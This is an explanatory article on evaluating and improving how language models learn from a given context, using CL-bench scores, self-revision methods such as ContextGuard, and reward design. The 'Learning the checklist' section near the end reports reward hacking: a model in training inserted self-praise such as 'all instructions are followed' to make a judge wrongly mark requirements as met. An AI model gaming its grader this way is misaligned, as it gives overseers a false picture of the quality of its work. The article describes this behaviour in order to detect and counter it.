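An answer may pass because the model found and copied the relevant text, followed an instruction without using any broader understanding of the material, or understood the new rules well enough to handle cases that differ from the one in the task.

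Kimi K2's answer to the gallium task met all 14 requirements. Dou and colleagues think the model did more than follow instructions, because it constructed a valid starting point for the simulation. But much of the answer could have been copied. The article gives the resource total of 609,592 tons and the production figure of 450 tons a year, and the user supplied the start year and the two yields.

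The figure for demand is the best evidence of something more. The model assumed that demand equaled supply, added 450 tons of production to 69 tons of recycling, and got 519 tons a year. But to meet the requirements, the answer only had to include an entry for demand, give its units, avoid inventing numbers and list any extra assumptions. No requirement specifies a correct value, so the full score is weak evidence that the assumption was sensible.

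A perfect score on a hard task doesn't prove understanding. In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), a short program solved all 15 documents in a test of tracking swaps. It used a fixed text pattern to find which two items each line swapped, then carried out the swaps, typically taking 0.26 milliseconds for 1,000 events. This worked because every line had the same form, and the program would probably have failed on a line worded differently.

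For many jobs, it doesn't matter which explanation is right. If the workflow is complete and the flight is legal, the drone operator has what they need. The explanation matters when a company wants to predict how the model will handle an untested order.

### Tests that separate the explanations

| Test | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Rules that contradict prior knowledge | The model answered from memory |
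| A reworded request or context | It matched a familiar wording |
| New cases under the same rules | It copied an answer from the text |
| Cases where a rule shouldn't apply | It obeyed the rule regardless of the situation |
| Every task that shares a context | It understood only part of the material |

**Contradicting prior knowledge** works best with two versions of the same document. In the earlier example of a limit changed from 30 to 40, an evaluator can run the task once with each version and once with no document. If the model switches to 40 when given the altered version, it is using the context. If it answers 30 every time, it isn't using the altered rule.

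The evaluator can find out why a model still answers 30 by separately asking it what limit the altered document gives. If the model replies 40 but then plans for 30, it found the new rule and failed to apply it. The four error labels don't capture this distinction, since an answer based on prior knowledge could count as either ignoring or misusing the context. Published error rates therefore don't show how often a model's prior knowledge overrides what it reads.

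A model can pass this test just by copying the number 40. It may also have good reason to fail if the altered rule looks dangerous, such as a tenfold increase in the dose of a medicine. It is safer to alter harmless details or to state clearly that the setting is fictional.

**Rewording** should leave the correct answer unchanged. An evaluator could rename the drone manual's functions, reorder its sections or phrase the operator's request differently, and compare results task by task. If the model passes the original and fails the reworded version, it may have relied on the original wording. Results normally vary somewhat between runs, so the evaluator should also run the original several times.

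**New cases** prevent copying if the context doesn't contain their answers. The evaluator could keep the manual and change the cargo, weather and destination so that a legal flight needs a different combination of functions. Changing only the drone's number would be a much weaker test, because the model could reuse the same workflow.

Cases where a rule shouldn't apply are especially useful for detecting blind obedience. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark built from such cases, gives an assistant the same user preference and the same request in two situations. The preference should guide the answer in one situation but not in the other, even though the user still holds it.

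In one part of the test, the assistant chooses among the same four replies in both situations. One reply follows the preference, one departs from it and acknowledges doing so, one departs from it without comment, and one answers an unrelated request. In the other part, the assistant writes its own reply. The test covers personal preferences, but its design would work equally well for rules in a manual that have exceptions.

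Strict scoring suits these pairs. An assistant that always follows the preference is right in one situation and wrong in the other, so averaging gives it 50%. If it has to get both right, it scores zero, which better reflects its inability to tell the situations apart.

Passing every task that shares a context would be stronger evidence that a model learned the context than passing one. Anyone with the marks for each task can count the contexts a model passes completely. Assuming every context had CL-bench's average of 3.8 tasks, GPT-5.1 would pass all the tasks for about 2 of the 500 contexts if results were independent, and for nearly 120 if tasks in the same context always passed or failed together.

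The drawback is that this makes strict scoring even stricter. The tasks in a context have 63.2 requirements in total, on average. If a judge had an independent 2% chance of wrongly failing each one, a model that answered everything perfectly would get full marks on only about 28% of contexts. The evaluator could reduce this problem by counting only the requirements that depend on the new knowledge and leaving out those about layout.

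A less strict measure is how often a model that passes one task also passes another from the same context. If GPT-5.1 did so half the time, compared with its overall pass rate of 23.7%, it might have learned some contexts well and others poorly. Some contexts might also just be easier. Comparing models would help separate these explanations, because a context is probably easy if nearly every model passes its tasks. The evaluator should analyze sequential tasks separately, since a model could pass the later ones by imitating any reference answers in the conversation.

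## Testing whether a method improves context learning

A developer who wants fewer near misses can have the model check and revise its answer. This is risky under strict scoring, because a repair counts only if nothing else breaks. For example, revising an answer that fails one of 17 requirements could break any of the 16 it already meets.

The repair and damage rates given earlier from *ContextGuard*, 34.3% and 9.3% for Qwen3.5-4B, suggest how risky revision is. If they applied evenly across requirements, revising an answer that fails one of 17 would repair 0.34 requirements on average and break about 1.5. The revised answer would meet all 17 about 7% of the time (0.343 × 0.907¹⁶). Revision would raise the requirement average only for answers that fail more than about 21% of their requirements, so it would lower the average for a typical near miss.

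Real changes cluster, which helps when testing a method. In the study, 28% of the answers with one failure passed afterwards, but 40% had more failures than before.

### How ContextGuard works

ContextGuard tries to reduce this damage by telling the model what to leave alone. It uses only prompts and doesn't change the model's weights.

1. The model receives the context and task, followed by a reminder to re-read all the instructions and a repeat of the final request. It then writes a new draft.
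2. The model audits the draft and makes four lists: requirements it has met, facts it has used correctly, things it may have missed, and things it may have got wrong.
3. The model makes extra checks that depend on the task's category. For procedural tasks, a separate prompt covers the order of steps, timing and safety conditions. Domain-knowledge tasks get a separate check of format. For rule systems and empirical data, the extra checks are part of the audit.
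4. The confirmed items become a protected list, and the doubtful ones become a list of things to fix. If there is nothing to fix, the draft is the final answer.
5. The model revises the draft once, with instructions to fix only the listed problems and to keep everything on the protected list.
6. A final check looks for signs of damage, such as a much shorter answer, missing protected content or a broken layout. If it finds any, the draft becomes the final answer.

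The protection is only an instruction, so the model can still change protected content. The same model writes the draft and audits it. If it marks a mistake as correct, the protected list makes that mistake harder to fix.

Step 6 falls back to the new draft, not to the answer the model would have given without the method, so an error introduced in step 1 can make the model fail a task it originally solved. The method also chooses its checks using CL-bench's category labels, which ordinary user requests don't have.

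### What happened to the scores

The study compares ContextGuard with direct answers and with ordinary self-revision, in which the model criticizes its answer once and rewrites it freely.

| Model | Method | Tasks solved (of 1,899) | Strict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Direct answer | 183 | 9.64% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Self-revision | 199 | 10.48% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | ContextGuard | 263 | 13.85% |
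| Qwen3.5-9B | Direct answer | 198 | 10.43% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | ContextGuard | 300 | 15.80% |

The smaller model solved more tasks with ContextGuard than the larger model did by answering directly. The study didn't run self-revision on the larger model.

On Qwen3.5-4B, the strict score rose by 3.2 to 4.9 points in each of the four categories, but results for smaller groups of tasks were uneven. The number of solved tasks rose from 9 to 18 out of 99 in healthcare but fell from 8 to 3 out of 57 in instructional procedures. *ContextGuard* also reports that self-revision "collapses" on inputs above 32,000 tokens, where the number of solved tasks fell from 7 to 4 out of 133.

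The requirement average rose by 1.86 points, less than half the rise in the strict score. The next table shows why by comparing each answer's original and final number of failures.

| Failures in the original answer | Tasks | Passed | Improved but still failed | Stayed in the same group | Got worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 183 | 123 | – | – | 60 |
| 1 | 243 | 68 | – | 77 | 98 |
| 2–3 | 567 | 59 | 85 | 301 | 122 |
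| 4–8 | 700 | 10 | 177 | 472 | 41 |
| More than 8 | 206 | 3 | 64 | 139 | 0 |

466 answers moved to a better group and 321 to a worse one. Of the 140 newly solved tasks, 127 had been near misses. With the method, the model also failed a third of the tasks it had originally solved.

Any method that changes answers would produce part of this pattern, because perfect answers can't improve and answers in the bottom group can't drop to a lower one.

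### The effect of the protected list

The most informative comparison in *ContextGuard* removes the protected list and keeps the rest of the method.

| Measure | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Failed requirements repaired | 34.0% | 34.3% |
| Met requirements broken | 9.5% | 9.3% |
| Change in requirement average | +1.65 points | +1.86 points |
| Tasks gained | 108 | 140 |
| Tasks lost | 88 | 60 |
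| Net gain in solved tasks | 20 | 80 |

The list barely changes how often the method repairs or breaks a requirement, but it quadruples the net gain in solved tasks. An evaluator who looked only at the requirement average would probably conclude that the list has no effect.

The 0.21-point difference in the average is about 66 of 31,607 requirements, yet the difference in solved tasks is 60. The list must therefore mainly have changed where the failures fell, leaving fewer in answers that were otherwise complete. This is plausible because a nearly complete answer has the most content to protect. Both versions also begin with a new draft, which may explain much of the repair and damage they share.

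The 60-task difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The study doesn't report how many tasks both versions solved, but the standard error of the difference is largest if they solved none in common. Even then, it would be √(263 + 203), or about 22 tasks, and the difference is 2.8 times that.

The study scores the version without the list at 11.06% (210 tasks) in its main ablation but 10.7% (203 tasks) in its detailed comparison. Excluding the 39 missing answers doesn't explain the difference, because 203 out of 1,860 is 10.9%. The difference is small compared with the effect of the list.

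Removing other parts of the method also lowered the score, to 12.84% without the category checks, 12.22% without the reminder and 10.53% without the whole audit.

### A paired test

The counts of tasks gained and lost allow a paired comparison of each method with direct answers, like the earlier one between two models. The net gain has a standard error, in tasks, of about:

√(tasks gained + tasks lost)

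| Method | Gained | Lost | Net gain | Standard error | Net gain ÷ standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-revision | 74 | 58 | 16 | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| ContextGuard without the protected list | 108 | 88 | 20 | 14.0 | 1.4 |
| ContextGuard | 140 | 60 | 80 | 14.1 | 5.7 |

A difference more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance. Self-revision's difference of 16 tasks is smaller than that. If self-revision had no real effect, a difference at least that large in either direction would occur about one time in five. ContextGuard's gain of 4.2 points is convincing, with a 95% interval of about ±1.5. The true standard error is larger because CL-bench's tasks share contexts, but even if all the tasks in a context always changed together, the gain would still be about 2.9 times its standard error.

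The test doesn't show what caused the gain. The model writes a new draft in response to a different prompt, and that alone would turn some failures into passes and some passes into failures, even without careful revision. Inconsistent judging also changes some results. *ContextGuard* reports about 97% agreement between repeated verdicts on whole answers, so judging the same answers twice could change about 57 verdicts.

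Random movement of this kind should produce about as many gains as losses, so it can't easily explain a net gain of 80. Either the reminder or the extra computation could explain it. ContextGuard uses three or four model calls for most tasks, compared with one for a direct answer.

### Controls with equal computation

Two more runs would help separate these explanations. In one, the evaluator would score the new draft by itself, which would show how much the reminder contributes. In the other, the model would use as many tokens as ContextGuard, but in a simpler way, such as writing several answers and choosing the most common conclusion.

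Zhong and colleagues tested their own method on GPT-5.1 with controls of the second kind. In their method, the model first reads the context and writes a private "contract", a list of the obligations that a valid answer must meet. It then answers, checks the answer against the contract and repairs any violations. The model never sees the benchmark's requirements.

| Method | Tokens generated per task | Strict score | Requirement average |
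|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 18,900 | 22.55% | 76.01% |
| Contract, then answer | 56,100 | 26.09% | 79.10% |
| Full method | 91,600 | 28.14% | 81.13% |
| Self-reflection | 94,500 | 23.02% | 71.24% |
| Majority vote | 94,500 | 24.12% | 74.23% |

The two controls used slightly more tokens than the full method and gained much less, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the result. The contract's content also matters. When the model received a contract written for a different task, its strict score fell to 19.80%.

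Self-reflection raised the strict score by half a point but lowered the requirement average by almost five points. Someone who looked only at the strict score would miss this damage and think the method harmless.

Three annotators also compared answers without knowing which method had produced them. They looked at 100 tasks that had changed from fail to pass and confirmed the change in 92. They didn't check tasks that had changed from pass to fail, so the audit didn't test whether the judge was equally accurate on those.

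The comparison with twelve existing methods, mentioned at the start, is weaker than it looks because it may have used only 300 tasks. Zhong and colleagues describe full-benchmark runs, but all twelve strict scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300 (20.67%, for example, is 62 out of 300). Most of the category scores also fit groups that add up to 300 tasks. With only 300 tasks, each score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, and an improvement of two or three points could easily have gone unnoticed.

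### Writing notes on the context in advance

*From Context to Skills* tests Ctx2Skill, a method in which models study a context before any user asks about it. This produces a short set of notes, or "skills", that the model later reads along with the context.

One copy of the model, the Challenger, writes five practice tasks about the context, each with its own requirements. A second copy, the Reasoner, attempts them using its current notes, and GPT-5.1 marks the answers under strict scoring. Other copies look for patterns in the failures and rewrite the Reasoner's notes. They also study the tasks the Reasoner solved and revise the Challenger's notes so that it sets harder tasks. The whole cycle runs five times.

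| Model | Direct answer | Notes written in one pass | Ctx2Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.1% | 12.3% | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 21.1% | 22.1% | 25.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 19.1% | 21.4% |

More practice made the notes worse. With GPT-4.1, the score fell from 15.9% with notes from the first round to 14.7% with notes from the fifth. *From Context to Skills* attributes this to increasingly extreme practice tasks, which fill the notes with advice that rarely applies. Ctx2Skill therefore keeps the hardest failure and the easiest success from each round and retests every version of the notes on them. It chooses the version with the highest product of the success rates on the hard and easy tasks, so a version that does well on hard tasks but poorly on easy ones scores badly.

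Always using the first round gained 4.8 points, while choosing a version in this way gained 5.4. The difference of 0.6 points, or about 11 tasks, could be chance.

The method also needs many model calls. By a rough count, five rounds and the retesting take up to 175 calls per context, or about 46 per task, since CL-bench averages 3.8 tasks per context. These calls would add little per request for a company that uses one manual for thousands of requests, but a fair test on CL-bench would give the direct method a similar number of calls. GPT-5.1 also marks both the practice tasks and the final test, so the notes may be partly fitted to its marking. Marking the final answers with another judge would be a simple way to check this.

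### Training on worked examples

A method can also change the model itself. In *Context-CoT*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on examples of reasoning from a context. They generated 705 contexts with 4,179 questions, and stronger "teacher" models wrote out their reasoning, first extracting the relevant rules and then applying them.

A teacher given the right answer may justify it without working it out from the context. The teachers therefore saw neither the reference answer nor the requirements at first. If an answer failed, the teacher was shown one requirement it had missed and tried again. From the reasoning that passed, the team selected the version best suited to the model being trained. The team preferred reasoning whose steps were about equally difficult for that model and that made it more confident of the right answer.

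| Training | Qwen3.5-4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.06% | 3.04% |
| Answers only | 9.32% | 4.25% |
| Reasoning by a teacher that saw the answer | 8.59% | 2.71% |
| Context-CoT | 12.85% | 7.57% |

These are good controls because all the trained versions used the same questions and the same amount of training. Jin and colleagues also report a paired test for Qwen3.5-4B, with 143 tasks gained and 83 lost. The net gain of 60 is four times its standard error. However, the headline score rises from 9.06% to 12.85%, which is a gain of 72 tasks, so the two results don't quite match.

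The untrained Qwen3.5-4B scored 9.06% in the Context-CoT study and 9.64% in the ContextGuard study, so Context-CoT's 12.85% and ContextGuard's 13.85% don't show which method is better. To find out, an evaluator would have to run both with the same settings and the same judge. The evaluator could also test whether the two gains add up when a model trained with Context-CoT uses ContextGuard.

*Learning to Learn from Context* reports a larger gain from similar training. The AllSpark Team trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on answers to questions about the team's rewritten public documents, which raised the model's CL-bench score from 13.7% to 22.8%. The team also did a rough, unofficial audit of where CL-bench's contexts came from. The score rose from 17.5% to 31.1% on tasks with fictional contexts, but only from 9.0% to 12.2% on tasks based on public documents. Memorized facts can't explain an improvement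 on fictional material, so this is good evidence that the model got better at using what it reads. The higher starting score on fictional tasks also fits the suspicion that invented contexts are easier.

### Strict or fractional rewards

The same choice between strict and partial credit arises in reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a judge marks them against a list of requirements, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The reward can be all-or-nothing, like the strict score, or give partial credit, like the requirement average.

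An all-or-nothing reward matches the final test but gives little guidance when the model rarely passes. If a model has a 10% chance of passing a task, eight independent attempts will all fail 43% of the time, and they will all get the same reward even if some were better than others. A fractional reward distinguishes between those attempts, but it also rewards the model for meeting easy requirements while neglecting a hard one.

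He and colleagues compared the two on Llama 4 Maverick, using their instruction-following benchmark, which has strict scoring.

| Reward | Single prompts | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7% | 51.0% | 42.4% | 51.4% |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4% | 56.4% | 51.5% | 58.1% |
| Half of each | 55.7% | 53.3% | 49.5% | 52.8% |
| Fractional | 49.8% | 64.4% | 46.5% | 53.6% |

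The paper concludes that stricter rewards work better, with the mixed reward in between. But it reports the mixed reward's mean as 55.7%, which is the same as that reward's score on single prompts and doesn't match its three category scores. The correct mean is 52.8%, which puts the mixed reward last. The fractional reward was also by far the best for instructions from earlier turns, the category most like learning from a context, though it made the model worse on single prompts than before training.

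The AllSpark Team got the opposite result on CL-bench. Training the model that scored 22.8% with a fractional reward raised its score to 24.6%, while training it with an equal mix of fractional and all-or-nothing rewards left the score at 22.8%. The team considered a purely all-or-nothing reward unworkable because the model would rarely receive it.

The two results may be compatible. Llama 4 Maverick already passed about half of the instruction-following benchmark, so an all-or-nothing reward could often distinguish good attempts from bad ones, whereas the AllSpark Team's model passed less than a quarter of CL-bench. A developer might therefore start with a fractional reward and switch to a strict one once the model passes regularly, though neither study tried this. The evidence is also weak, because the 1.8-point gain on CL-bench is about 34 tasks, which is within the margin of error unless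 a paired test shows otherwise.

### Learning the checklist

A model trained on lists of requirements may learn to raise its scores from the judge without giving better answers. He and colleagues found that, early in training, their model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to wrongly mark requirements as met. They trained a judge on human verdicts and added two requirements to every list, one forbidding this sort of self-praise and one requiring a complete final sentence. They report that these changes solved the problem.

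After the AllSpark Team trained its model with the fractional reward, the model's median answer grew from 1,492 to 2,569 tokens, and it failed about 2% more of the requirements that forbid made-up facts. A longer answer has more chances to meet a requirement, and a fractional reward barely penalizes one invented fact if the extra text meets two other requirements. Penalizing long reasoning shortened the answers but lowered the CL-bench score to 20.9%, below the score before reinforcement learning.

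A second benchmark can help show whether a gain on the first carries over to other kinds of context. *Learning to Learn from Context* describes two versions of a model, trained on answers from different teachers, that scored 24.5% and 24.6% on CL-bench after reinforcement learning, but 9.1% and 13.8% on CL-bench Life. In the version that scored 9.1%, reinforcement learning had raised the CL-bench score by 4.7 points and lowered the CL-bench Life score by 1.3. That drop is only about five tasks, but there is no sign that the gain carried over to the everyday records in CL-bench Life.

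Developers could also hold back a random third of each list of requirements during training and have the judge mark those only at the end. If the model improves on the rewarded requirements but not on the held-back ones, it has mostly learned to satisfy the checklist.
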